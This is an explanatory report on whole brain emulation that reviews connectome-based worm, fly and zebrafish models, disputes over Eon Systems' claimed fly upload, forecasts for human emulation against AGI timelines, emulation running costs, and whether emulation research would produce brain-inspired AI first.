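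BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is one of the most detailed attempts so far. Its builders gave the neurons realistic shapes, divided them into compartments and connected them according to the worm's wiring. They then tuned the connections to match recordings of real worms and linked the network to a soft simulated body. The virtual worm moved towards an attractive target in a zigzag, as real worms do. However, the model includes only 136 of the worm's 302 neurons, and this movement is a small part of the behaviour of real worms, which also learn, mate and lay eggs.

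### A fly brain made of identical neurons

The most convincing models so far are of the fruit fly *Drosophila*, even though it has several hundred times as many neurons as the worm. Shiu and colleagues based their model on FlyWire, a connectome of an adult female's brain with 139,255 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Software traced the neurons, and people spent 33 person-years correcting the first version. FlyWire also gives a probable neurotransmitter for most neurons, so modellers can guess whether a neuron excites or inhibits its targets.

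Shiu and colleagues turned this map into a very simple working model of 127,400 neurons, all with the same properties. Each is a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron that rests at −52 millivolts and fires when its voltage reaches −45. The voltage decays toward rest with a time constant of 20 milliseconds, and input from other neurons fades with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. When neuron j fires, the input to neuron i rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse from j to i, or falls by that amount if j is inhibitory. No neuron fires until someone stimulates the model. Shiu and colleagues had to fit only the 0.275 and took the other constants from earlier work on flies.

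Shiu and colleagues first tested their fly brain model on feeding. A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and a motor neuron called MN9 lifts the largest segment. When they stimulated the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread through the simulated brain and MN9 fired. Stimulating the sugar neurons on one side made the MN9 on the opposite side fire harder, which fits how a real fly curves its proboscis towards the food.

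The model also made predictions that nobody had tested. Earlier work had linked a group of taste neurons called Ir94e to attraction to mild salt. In the model, these neurons suppressed feeding but, unlike bitter-sensing neurons, couldn't block the response to strong sugar. Shiu and colleagues then activated the same neurons in live flies with light (optogenetics), and both predictions held. In a separate circuit that makes a fly clean its antennae, two groups of touch neurons connect directly to the same target, with 103 and 78 synapses. Although both groups have many connections to the target, the model predicted that only the first would activate it strongly, and recordings from live flies matched that prediction. The second group probably has a weaker effect because it also excites neurons that inhibit the target, but Shiu and colleagues have tested that explanation only in the model.

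### What the 91 percent measures

Shiu and colleagues report that 91 percent of the 164 model predictions they could check agreed with experiments. Most of these predictions came from one screen of 106 types of neuron in the fly's feeding region, which tested whether activating each type would make the fly extend its proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause extension, and 10 of them did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 of them did.

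In the screen, the model correctly predicted whether a neuron type would affect the proboscis for 101 of 106 types, or 95 percent. Always predicting no effect would have scored 87 percent, because only 14 of the types had any. The more impressive result is that 10 of the model's 11 positive predictions were right. Shiu and colleagues also report 84 percent accuracy without the screen, which is about 49 correct out of about 58 predictions.

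The score mostly covers yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to a taste or whether silencing it weakens a reflex. It doesn't measure how well the model reproduces a fly's behaviour over time. Shiu and colleagues say the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate, and that it may simulate precise timing poorly.

The model's mistakes are also informative. In live flies, activating an inhibitory cell type called Phantom triggers feeding, possibly by silencing another inhibitory neuron. The model can't reproduce this because its neurons are silent at rest, so there is no activity to inhibit. Another cell type, Usnea, matters for feeding in live flies but not in the model. When Shiu and colleagues disabled a gene that Usnea needs to process neuropeptides, the flies fed less, much as they did when Usnea was silenced. The wiring diagram doesn't show neuropeptide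 signaling.

Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, rate models on a scale from pure simulation to emulation. The fly model does well on wiring and number of neurons, but it has no plasticity or neuromodulation, and its neurons differ only in whether they excite or inhibit. It is an impressive partial emulation of a few circuits within a rough model of the whole brain.

### Training what the map leaves out

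Machine learning can also be used to estimate the missing biology. In *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (2024), Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues modelled the part of the fly's visual system that detects motion. Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types and about 1.5 million connections. They pieced the wiring together from several earlier partial maps and kept it fixed during training. They didn't know how quickly each type of neuron responds, what its resting voltage is, or how strong a single synapse is between any two types. Because neurons of the same type share these values, the network had only 734 unknown numbers.

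To find the fly model's unknown parameters, Lappalainen and colleagues trained it by gradient descent to estimate how each part of the scene in a video was moving. A small added network read out the estimate, but it received the neurons' activity at only one instant, so the fly model itself had to detect the motion. The training used no recordings of neural activity, so existing recordings could be used to test the model.

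The results agreed with 26 earlier studies. Some of the fly's visual neurons respond more to light getting brighter and others to light getting dimmer. Experimenters had established this preference for 32 cell types, and the trained networks, taken together, predicted all 32 correctly. They also predicted that the T4 and T5 neurons, the fly's known motion detectors, are sensitive to direction.

Lappalainen and colleagues found that the detailed wiring and the training task both contributed to the model's accuracy. Networks with the right wiring but random values for the 734 parameters still predicted light and dark preferences well, but predicted direction preferences poorly. Trained networks with only a coarse map of which cell types connect predicted neural activity poorly.

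This is good evidence that a wiring diagram can make up for a lot of missing measurements, at least where researchers know what a circuit is for. A motion circuit's task is obviously to detect motion, but it's much harder to name the task for neurons involved in hunger, sleep or mating. Lappalainen and colleagues also trained 50 networks with the same wiring, and these performed similarly despite ending up with different values for the missing measurements. At most one set of values could match the real fly, and task performance alone can't identify it.

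### Did a company upload a fruit fly?

In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company that employs Shiu, released a video of a virtual fly walking towards food, stopping to clean its antennae and then eating. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced the result in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* (2026), claiming "91% behavior accuracy" from the wiring, the synapse counts, the labels for excitation and inhibition, and a simple neuron model. Futurism quoted co-founder Alex Wissner-Gross as writing that the video showed "a copy of a biological brain" moving a body.

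Two days later the company published a more modest technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). It shows that the virtual fly combined several existing models.

| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Activity spreading through the brain | Shiu and colleagues' model |
| Vision | Lappalainen and colleagues' network, which had little effect on behaviour |
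| Body | NeuroMechFly, a published model with 87 joints and the shape of a scanned fly |
| Leg movements while walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |
| Link from the senses to the brain | Eon's choice of which sensory neurons to stimulate and how strongly |
| Link from the brain to the body | Eon's hand-set rules for a few neurons |

The simulated brain and body exchanged information every 15 milliseconds. When virtual dust built up on the fly, for instance, Eon's software stimulated the touch neurons of the antennae. Activity spread through the wiring to a descending neuron, one of the cells that carry commands from the brain to the rest of the body. When that cell fired, separate software carried out the cleaning movement. Other descending neurons set the fly's speed and direction. Eon used only a handful of the more than 1,000 descending neurons in a real fly.

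The connectome therefore helped determine when the fly stopped, turned or ate, but not how its legs moved. Eon Systems compares its method to predicting a car's path from the steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. That is a reasonable way to build a demonstration, but an upload would also need to simulate the mechanisms this method leaves out. The company acknowledges that learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing too, and that its results don't prove that structure alone can produce a fly's full range of behaviour.

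The technical account doesn't explain the 91 percent figure, which matches the score in Shiu's 2024 paper for predictions about neurons and reflexes in a model without a body. Nobody appears to have scored the virtual fly's behaviour against that of real flies. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, Eon had published code for the brain model but not for the link to the body, which was the new part. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that Kenneth Hayworth, a neuroscientist who advised the company privately, said he had told it not to claim an upload without very good evidence.

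An experiment published about two weeks later shows why realistic walking is weak evidence that a brain model is accurate. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) built a network from the worm's connectome and attached it to a virtual fly. They trained another artificial network to convert the worm network's activity into leg movements, and the fly walked. Worms have no legs, so the ability to walk must have come from the trained network. Eon's fly had a different design, with its walking controllers trained separately from the brain model, but the same caution applies because a video doesn't show which part of the system produced a movement.

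### A map with a nerve cord, and a fly that plays Doom

The FlyWire map covers a fly's brain but not its ventral nerve cord, the equivalent of a spinal cord, which controls the legs and wings. In June 2026 a team led by Harvard Medical School and Princeton University published the first connectome to include both. According to Business News This Week's *Researchers Publish First Complete Connectome of Fruit Fly Brain and ‘Spinal Cord’*, the team found that many of a fly's behaviours are controlled by local circuits in the body parts involved. A model of the brain alone leaves those circuits out.

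On 3 September, Google and the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia released another such map, this time of a male fruit fly. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* (2026) calls the map, known as MaleCNS, the largest brain map to date. Leong's *Google Mapped A Fruit Fly Brain* (2026) reports that it contains over 166,000 neurons and about 125 million connections. IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain* gives more than 300 million connections, possibly because it counts them differently.

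With the nerve cord included, modellers could in principle trace a signal from the eye to the motor neurons of a leg, instead of relying on hand-set rules like Eon's. Most of the early public demonstrations did the easier job of connecting simulations of the map to video games. Within days, programmers had connected them to *Doom*, *Super Mario 64*, *Minecraft* and *Beat Saber*.

Alex Wormuth's *Doom* project, which uses a model of a fly's brain to play the game, is one of the more biologically ambitious efforts. His software converts each frame into signals for the model's light-sensing neurons and translates the resulting activity into moving, turning and shooting. When the character gets hurt, the software stimulates two dopamine neurons. This changes the strength of nearly 4,200 connections in the mushroom body, the part of the brain where flies form learned associations. But Wormuth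 says he has no evidence that the model is learning to survive longer, and an earlier version failed his tests of conditioning, according to the Russian games site PlayGround.ru. The programmer also has to decide what each pattern of activity means in the game, because flies have no neurons for actions such as firing a shotgun.

*Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) gives several reasons why the flies in these demonstrations aren't uploaded flies. Most of the demonstrations whose code Mineault could find didn't run a full loop from sensation to movement. The maker of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it was overtrained on a single song, couldn't play others and made little use of visual input. Other projects trained a flexible controller on top of the connectome, or adjusted the connectome's weights until the model performed well. Such training can make many different networks play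 well, so good play is weak evidence that a model reproduces the fly's brain.

Mineault also objects that synapse counts leave out much of what a model needs, such as how much current passes through each synapse and how long the synapse takes to act. He expects wiring to reveal more in flies than in mammals, because fly brains are very similar to one another and mammalian cortex depends more on learning. If he's right, even a very good fly model would be weak evidence that the same method could work for a person.

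### Recording almost a whole brain in zebrafish

Zebrafish larvae are small and transparent, so researchers can watch most of the brain at work. They breed fish whose neurons glow when calcium flows in, which happens when a neuron fires, and film the brain through a microscope. Zanichelli and colleagues report recordings that cover about 80 percent of a larva's brain, a larger share than for any other animal they examined. But this method, called calcium imaging, usually captures only 1 to 30 frames per second, too few to resolve individual spikes. The recordings last minutes to hours, and the fish usually can't move its head. A faster method that tracks voltage directly can now follow tens of thousands of zebrafish neurons, but only for short periods.

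Researchers can also use these recordings to test how well a model forecasts what the neurons will do next. In ZAPBench, a benchmark that Lueckmann and colleagues released in 2025, models receive a stretch of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in one fish and predict the next 30 seconds. A good forecast doesn't require a good copy of the brain, because a program can find statistical patterns in the recording without representing any synapses. Calcium signals also change slowly enough that assuming little will change can work for a moment or two. Researchers are tracing the same fish's connectome, and it is extremely rare to have both recordings and wiring from one animal. Once they finish, the benchmark should become more useful, since they could test whether the wiring improves the forecasts.

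Zebrafish models that use wiring data have each covered only a single circuit so far. One predicted the activity of the neurons that hold the eyes steady after they move. Separate models with simulated bodies reproduce how the fish swims along with moving scenery, which helps it avoid drifting in a current.

### Telling an emulation from a trained controller

The dispute over Eon's fly led the Carboncopies Foundation, a non-profit that promotes brain emulation, to publish *The risk of "Science by Press Release" in the brain emulation community*, which calls for agreed standards. The experiments on worms, flies and fish suggest what those standards could include.

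One test could be a stricter embodied Turing test, in which researchers fix the model and its links to the body before putting it in new situations. The *Beat Saber* fly fails this test when the song changes. The Ir94e prediction is a small success, because the effect of those neurons on feeding was unknown when the model was built. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* suggests looking inside the brain model as well. A fly has a ring of neurons that works as a compass, with a bump of activity that moves around the ring as the fly turns. An emulated fly should have the same bump, moving correctly as the virtual body turns. This is realistic, since an earlier model built from similar simple neurons reproduced the compass.

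Lesion tests, which silence the same neurons in the model and the animal, are harder to pass by accident. Shiu and colleagues tried one with the fly's response to water. Experiments in live flies confirmed five of the six cell types that the model marked as necessary and four of the five that it marked as unnecessary. This is a good result for a model with one fitted number, but it concerns a single reflex. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, an analysis of the same wiring, suggests that fly brain activity divides into small, largely independent circuits. If so, success with feeding is weak evidence of success with navigation or courtship, and researchers would need to test lesions across the whole brain.

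Scrambling the wiring tests whether a model's behaviour depends on the connectome. With the correct connection weights, sugar activated MN9 in every simulation. When Shiu and colleagues randomly shuffled the weights, it did so in only 1 of 100. But a random shuffle is a weak test because it destroys nearly all of the brain's organisation. A fairer control would keep each neuron's number of connections but change its partners. If the model includes trained parts, researchers should also retrain them from scratch for every scrambled version. Otherwise the real wiring could perform better simply because the controller was tuned to it. In Eon's fly, scrambling the brain would probably ruin the timing of feeding and cleaning but not the walking style, which comes from the trained controllers.

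No current whole-brain fly model has passed a test of learning. A real fly that receives a shock along with an odour will later avoid the odour, and an emulated fly given similar training should learn to do the same, and forget, at similar rates. In a harder test, researchers would train a living fly to avoid one of two odours, map its brain, and check whether the resulting model avoids the same one. This would show whether a scan can capture something an individual has learned, which copying a particular person would require. The model might fail even with a perfect wiring diagram, because the memory could lie in changes to synaptic strength that a count of synapses doesn't reveal.

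## When could a human brain be emulated, and will advanced AI come first?

Nobody has emulated even a worm's brain, so anyone predicting when a human brain will first be emulated has to guess how long several unfinished steps will take. Published guesses range from the late 2040s to the twenty-second century. Most forecasts give earlier dates for human-level AI, and AI has already started to speed up emulation research.

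### Where the 2064 estimate comes from

The prediction of human emulation by about 2064 comes from *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development* (Sandberg, 2014), though later texts sometimes credit it to the 2008 roadmap. In the roadmap, Sandberg and Bostrom did give dates for hardware. They expected computers fast enough for a spiking model by 2019 and for one with ion channels by 2033.

Sandberg generated 100,000 scenarios with a Monte Carlo model, which repeatedly draws a random value for each unknown and calculates the result. In each scenario, emulation required affordable computing, a way to scan a whole human brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a working model.

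For computing, the program drew a level of detail, usually within a level or so of ion channels and voltages, which set the required speed C. It also drew a budget B between $1 million and $1 billion, and a curve M(t) for how much computing a dollar would buy in year t. Sandberg made these curves by fitting an S-shape to random resamplings of historical data, so progress eventually levelled off. Hardware was ready in the first year when

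M(t) × B ≥ C

The program then picked a year within the next three decades for serious brain-scale research to begin. Scanning took about ten years from that point, give or take ten. Neuroscience started from the same year but had a much wider spread, with a standard deviation of 30 years. Emulation arrived when the slowest of the three was ready:

T = max(T_hardware, T_scanning, T_neuroscience)

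If hardware were ready in 2040, scanning in 2050 and neuroscience in 2070, emulation would arrive in 2070, and a faster scanner would make no difference.

Among the scenarios that ended in emulation, a quarter reached it before 2053, half before 2064 and three-quarters before 2080. The chance of emulation before 2040 was 2.4 percent. In a fifth of all scenarios, computers never became good enough. Including those scenarios would move the date by which emulation has even odds to around 2070. Even this later date assumes that the neuroscience problem has a solution.

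The result depends heavily on the computing curve. An earlier version with older data gave a median of 2059, but computers never became good enough in 51 percent of its scenarios. Robin Hanson objected to that version in *Computing cost floor soon*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, because he found it implausible that computing costs would soon permanently stop falling, or that a project's budget would never grow. Sandberg's later paper also tries a curve with no floor on costs. This moves the median later, to 2115, because a single exponential fitted to the whole record grows more slowly than computing has since 2000.

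Hardware was the last piece to arrive in 56 percent of the main model's scenarios, neuroscience in 35 percent and scanning in 8 percent. Those shares now look out of date because AI companies build computers that cost many times Sandberg's $1 billion limit, which makes hardware less likely to be the final obstacle and neuroscience more likely. Sandberg also found neuroscience the hardest part to estimate. He represents neuron tracing, laboratory experiments and validation with one random number, so the model can't be used to identify which of them would cause a delay. *Will We Hit a Wall?* similarly criticizes most emulation forecasts for covering only some of the required technologies.

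### What researchers expect

Schons expects a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s and a human one by the late 2040s. He calls these dates optimistic, and they depend on someone first emulating a brain with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years. He allows for the mouse taking ten years longer and the human 20 to 50 years longer, which would put human emulation as late as the late 2090s. The Allen Institute, a research organisation in Seattle, said in May 2026 that human emulation was probably a few decades away. One of its scientists co-wrote the 2025 report that Schons led, so the two forecasts aren't independent.

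Neuroscientists outside the field expect a much longer wait. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie surveyed 312 of them between August and October 2024 for *What are memories made of?* (2025). The survey defined an emulation as a digital brain that copies the original's internal causal structure closely enough to behave indistinguishably from it. The median respondent was 10 percent confident of a human emulation by 2075, 50 percent by 2125 and 90 percent by 2200. The 50 percent dates were 2045 for the worm and 2065 for the mouse.

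These numbers are less precise than they look. Respondents had to choose from a list of years that jumped from 2095 to 2125 and then to 2150, so an answer of 2125 could mean anything from about 2110 to the late 2130s. Only 12 percent of the memory specialists and 7 percent of the computational neuroscientists who received the invitation replied. Those who did answered before LICONN and PATHFINDER appeared in 2025.

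The survey's median respondent gave a 40 percent chance that an emulation reproducing an animal's long-term memories could in theory be made from its preserved brain, and a 62 percent chance if researchers had also recorded that animal's brain cells. These estimates are hard to reconcile with 90 percent confidence in a human emulation by 2200. Some respondents may have assumed that emulation is possible when they gave dates, or had in mind an emulation without the original's memories.

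McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025), in *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, surveyed 22 people who work on preserving the dead in the hope of reviving them. On average, they gave a 62 percent chance that emulation would ever be technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025. Fifteen of the 22 expected it to arrive before the other proposed methods, which would repair or rebuild the body. But they answered on the assumption that technology had advanced as far as necessary, and nobody gave a date for emulation. As McKenzie and colleagues acknowledge, people who have spent years on biostasis are also likely to be optimistic about it.

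### Forecasts for human-level AI

Forecasts of AGI vary nearly as much, partly because forecasters define it differently. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews them for RAND, a research organisation. Language models wrote most of the first draft, and the human researchers checked and revised it. Prediction markets and models based on computing trends put AGI in the 2030s. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour.

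The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts that advanced AI will arrive relatively early. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead of the group estimate that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. METR, which tests AI systems, found that the best model it evaluated in early 2026 succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a person at least 16 hours. At the estimated rate, seven more doublings would bring that to about 2,000 hours, or a working year, in the second half of 2028. This is only an extrapolation from software tasks, which are one kind of work, and METR considers measurements beyond 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

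The Forecasting Research Institute reports much later dates in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). Its median expert expects AGI in 2050, and its median superforecaster (someone with an unusually good forecasting record) expects it in 2047. Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the experts considered 80 percent likely. The definition of AGI is demanding, since AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute says that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

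| Forecast | Method | What has to arrive | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | 100,000 random scenarios | Human emulation, if it ever arrives | Median 2064; middle half 2053 to 2080 |
| Schons, 2026 | Personal judgement, informed by experts | Generic human emulation | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |
| Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024 survey | 312 neuroscientists | Emulation of at least one human | 10% by 2075; 50% by 2125 |
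| AI researchers, 2023 survey | Large expert survey | Machines better than people at every task | Median 2047 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026 | Expert panel and superforecasters | AGI, if it arrives before 2100 | Medians 2050 and 2047 |

The two sets of forecasts overlap only when an optimistic emulation date is paired with a late AGI date. Schons's date for emulation, the late 2040s, is close to the Forecasting Research Institute's median dates for AGI. But if AGI arrived in the 2030s, it would come before emulation in nearly all of Sandberg's scenarios, and the neuroscientists give emulation only a 10 percent chance by 2075.

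Even the overlap probably overstates the chance that emulation comes first, because the dates aren't independent. If AI progress were slow, software for tracing neurons and fitting brain models would probably improve slowly too, which would delay emulation. The first human emulation might also run slowly or be unable to form new memories, in which case it wouldn't meet the institute's standard for AGI.

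### AI now speeds up emulation

In 2014, Sandberg listed software intelligence among the things emulation would make possible. AI not modelled on the brain has since become far more capable than any brain model. Schons says he first took an interest in emulation because he hoped AI built from human brains might share human values, but AI has developed so quickly that he's now less sure.

AI has already made brain mapping much cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that reconstructing a neuron cost about $16,500 for the first worm connectome and roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, and they attribute much of the drop to AI-driven tracing. Modellers also use tools from AI. They tune neuron models with gradient descent and can now simulate an insect's entire nervous system on a single graphics processor.

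These gains don't reduce the cost of the whole project by the same factor. If proofreading makes up 95 percent of the cost of a brain map, using AI to make it 84 times cheaper would cut the total cost about 16-fold, and even free proofreading would cut it only 20-fold. With PATHFINDER, people can check about 67,200 cubic micrometres of tissue an hour, so a mouse brain would still take about 3,700 person-years.

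Schons doubts that AI can speed up everything else to the same degree. Emulation has dozens of interdependent steps, many involving living or preserved tissue, and some of the laboratory skills take years to learn.

### How long after AGI?

The 2026 memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates how long a human emulation would take if AGI arrived tomorrow. It assumes that AI would make neuron tracing almost free and design much better experiments, but three physical tasks would still take time.

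One task is to find the rules by which neurons change over hours and days. Technicians could grow human neurons from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them after a set interval and measure their molecules. Measuring a neuron destroys it, so each neuron provides data from only one moment. Neurons also need one to three months to mature, and growing more at once doesn't shorten that time.

Researchers would then have to test the whole process on at least one mouse, and probably several, before risking a human brain. The author allows several months for this, assuming each round of testing takes about two months.

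The human scan would come last. Technicians would divide the brain into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimetre, and each block would need four to five days of processing and imaging. Finishing the scan in one year would require about 16,000 fast microscopes and 1,000 to 2,000 workers. More equipment would shorten the scan, but the chemistry alone would take several weeks.

The author concludes that all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year.

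Six months looks too short even by the memo's own numbers. Finishing the scan in three months would require about 64,000 microscopes, but manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable ones a year. The fast, high-resolution microscopes the memo describes don't exist yet.

The weakest assumption concerns plasticity, because nobody knows how many measurements researchers would need to learn its rules. The memo estimates that a million measurements would cost about $100 million, 100 million would cost $5 billion to $10 billion, and 10 billion would cost at least $500 billion. Neurons in a dish may also follow different rules from neurons in a brain, in which case even a huge dataset could be misleading. Researchers would also have to check that the finished emulation didn't slowly go wrong. At five times human speed, testing a year of its life would take about ten weeks.

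Other assumptions may be too pessimistic. AI could learn the plasticity rules by simulating the molecules inside synapses, without waiting for neurons to grow. The memo estimates that this would currently cost $20,000 to $2 million per measurement, compared with $30 to $100 in a laboratory, but better algorithms could narrow the gap. A superintelligent AI might also find a better way to scan brains, though the author admits to not having examined this closely.

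Some of the work could also be finished before AGI arrives. According to Schons, a US National Institutes of Health programme aims to map a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. A generic emulation with no lasting plasticity would also be quicker to make, because its builders could skip the first job. But if the emulation must faithfully copy a person and still be able to learn, a delay of several years seems more likely than one of six months.

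### What an emulation would cost to run

The first emulations would also be expensive to run. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that each one would need 10,000 to 40,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with 20,000 as the central figure. An AI model helped write the memo and produced most of the appendices containing these calculations, so they are worth checking.

The number of chips depends mainly on memory. A model that uses 16 bytes for each of a brain's 170 trillion synapses would fill about 2.7 petabytes. Adding the information needed for plasticity brings this to about 5 petabytes, and storing some numbers less precisely reduces it to 3.5. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model would need about 44,000 of them, close to the top of the range. The lower estimates assume that programmers could delete many of the weakest synapses without changing how the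 emulation behaves. Nobody has shown that this works in a detailed brain model, so 40,000 is a safer estimate than 20,000.

The table assumes a price of $2 per chip per hour, and compares the cost with a senior professional who earns $200 an hour.

| | 10,000 chips | 20,000 chips | 40,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per hour | $20,000 | $40,000 | $80,000 |
| Multiple of human cost, at human speed | 100 | 200 | 400 |
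| Multiple of human cost, at five times human speed | 20 | 40 | 80 |
| AI models the same chips could run | 625 to 1,250 | 1,250 to 2,500 | 2,500 to 5,000 |

The last row assumes that a leading AI model needs 8 to 16 chips, which would cost $16 to $32 an hour. Future models may need more, but even if one needed 100 chips, 20,000 chips could run 200 copies. Five times human speed is also optimistic, since the largest simulation so far ran at least 65 times slower than real time.

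The cost gap can be even wider for a single task. Using a current AI model to write a 2,000-word memo costs less than ten cents, while an emulated person might need several hours at $40,000 an hour. A careful AI system might cost more because it would read sources and write several drafts, but even if it used a thousand times as much text, the memo would cost under $100.

Cheaper chips would eventually let an emulation compete with a human worker, but they wouldn't help it much against AI, which would run on the same chips. Emulations would therefore be worth the money mainly for work that requires a human mind, or a particular person's mind. There would be few emulations at first. The memo uses a forecast of 40 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2026, and 1 percent of that capacity would run about 20 emulations.

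### What could put emulation first

A long halt in AI development would be the most obvious way for emulation to come first. If emulation research continued as Schons expects, a halt starting now would have to last more than 20 years to reach his optimistic date, and 40 to 70 years to cover the delays he allows for. A halt that started just before AGI could be much shorter, provided scientists could still use the AI already built. The memo gives only about a 1 percent chance that governments would sustain a halt and emulations would prove useful during it.

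Emulation could also catch up if it received as much money as AI. The memo estimates that current spending on emulation is probably in the low tens of millions of dollars a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of spending on AI. Funding on AI's scale could pay for thousands of microscopes and for experiments on many species at once. However, new staff would need years of training, and investors who want human-level AI have little reason to choose the slower route.

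A much simpler brain model may turn out to be enough. If researchers could work out a neuron's behaviour from its type and wiring, they could skip most of the molecular measurements. In Sandberg's model, emulation sometimes arrives early because a crude level of detail is sufficient. He also warns that when neuroscience is the last obstacle, a breakthrough could come suddenly after years of little apparent progress.

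A simpler model could also be much cheaper to run. Joe Carlsmith's central estimate, from 2020, is that 10¹⁵ operations a second would be enough to match the brain's cognitive abilities. About 15 H100s can run at that speed, for $30 an hour. But they have only 1.2 terabytes of memory, less than a hundredth of a byte for each synapse in a human brain. A model that small would have to leave out nearly all of the individual wiring, so it might think as well as a person without reproducing any particular person's brain.

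## Would emulation research produce brain-inspired AI before it produced an emulation?

A model that thought as well as a person without copying anyone's wiring would be neuromorphic AI, not an emulation. Several writers on emulation expect the research to produce neuromorphic AI first, because it seems to require only part of the knowledge that an emulation does. If they're right, a laboratory could work towards an emulation for decades, and AI companies could use its results long before it finished.

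### The argument in four steps

1. An emulation needs every component that matters to how a brain works, and one bad component can spoil the copy.
2. A useful AI may need only some of those components, because engineers can put their own algorithms in place of the rest.
3. Researchers will work out the components gradually, and some will take much longer than others.
4. People outside the project can use each component as soon as they learn about it.

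Somebody could therefore build a brain-inspired AI while the emulation was still missing several parts.

Bostrom gave a short version of this argument in The Conversation in 2014. Scientists already knew a few of the brain's principles, such as reinforcement learning and the hierarchical processing of perceptions. He thought a few more might let programmers build a working AI without reproducing the biology accurately. He expected emulation research to yield this neuromorphic AI first, then a crude emulation with a distorted, roughly human mind, and only later a faithful copy of a person. The participants in a 2011 workshop on AI risk had also expected neuromorphic AI to come before emulation.

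Bostrom didn't welcome the prospect of brain-inspired AI coming first. He compared borrowing from the brain to copying a classmate's exam answers, which can earn a good mark without much understanding. But he also wrote that emulation would need no deep theoretical breakthrough. This leaves a gap in his argument, because it isn't obvious why work that needs no new theory would supply the principles that brain-inspired AI requires.

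Later writers on AI risk have tried to fill that gap with the idea of a partial brain emulation. Even a model of a single neuron, which couldn't talk or think, would count if it stayed accurate for weeks, because it would have to include the rules by which neurons change. A method for building such a model would be nearly as useful to other people as the model itself. On this view, an emulation project would help AI developers if it got some of the brain's working parts into a computer, even if it didn't produce a theory of intelligence.

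Partial emulations would probably exist for a long time before a whole one, because some features of the brain are much harder to study than others. The surface of the cortex is easier to reach than the brainstem, and spikes are easier to record than the slow changes in gene activity that affect a neuron over hours. A circuit that repeats across the cortex is easier to work out than one that occurs only once. More money would speed up all of this work, but researchers would probably still understand the easiest features before the hardest.

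One suggested way to keep an emulation project's partial results out of AI is secrecy, but it would be hard to maintain. A human emulation would take many years and need thousands of microscopes and workers, and some of those workers would eventually leave for other jobs. Even the news that a method worked would help competitors.

Another suggestion is to copy the brain blindly and publish nothing until the whole copy runs. But most proposals for making emulation practical depart from blind copying, for example by leaving out detail, reusing one neuron model for many cells or training a model to supply missing values. A team that could copy a whole brain would also have been able to copy a small piece of cortex earlier.

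A project could also leave out lasting plasticity, on the theory that the valuable knowledge is about how the brain learns. This would reveal less, but the emulation couldn't learn. It might behave like the original for half a minute and then go wrong when it needed to remember something new.

### An invented example with six components

The following numbers are invented and only show how the argument works. Suppose that an emulation needs six components: the wiring, the strengths of the synapses, the way neurons fire, the learning rule, the chemical signals that spread beyond synapses, and the circuits behind innate drives such as hunger. Suppose also that researchers have a 0.7 chance of solving each one by some date, and that success with one doesn't affect the others. The chance that they will have solved all six is

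0.7⁶ ≈ 0.12

Now suppose that AI developers could make something valuable from any three. The chance that researchers will have solved at least three is 1 minus the chance that they have solved none, one or two:

1 − (0.3⁶ + 6 × 0.7 × 0.3⁵ + 15 × 0.7² × 0.3⁴) ≈ 0.93

At that date, brain-inspired AI would be possible and emulation impossible in about 81 percent of cases.

The assumption that any three components will do is generous. A map of one person's synapses is essential for copying that person, but it may be worthless to an AI company. The learning rule is the most likely to be indispensable to both. If AI developers need the learning rule and any two of the other five components, their chance falls to

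0.7 × [1 − (0.3⁵ + 5 × 0.7 × 0.3⁴)] ≈ 0.68

The emulation still has a 0.12 chance, since it always needed all six.

The components in the example might not be independent, because a better microscope or a rich funder could help with several at once. Suppose the field is equally likely to have a good period, in which each component has a 0.9 chance of success, or a bad one, in which each has a 0.5 chance. The average chance is still 0.7, but successes now tend to come together, so the gap narrows.

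The other change concerns how precise the learning rule must be. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* points out that small molecular differences can alter how people learn and feel. For example, benzodiazepines impair memory formation, and lack of sleep disrupts memory consolidation. A copy of a particular person would need a learning rule that got such effects roughly right, while an AI developer needs only a rule that learns well. Suppose the chance of finding the exact rule is 0.4 and the chance of finding a usable approximation is still 0.7.

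| Assumption | Chance that emulation is possible | Chance that brain-inspired AI is possible |
|---|---|---|
| AI needs any three components | 0.12 | 0.93 |
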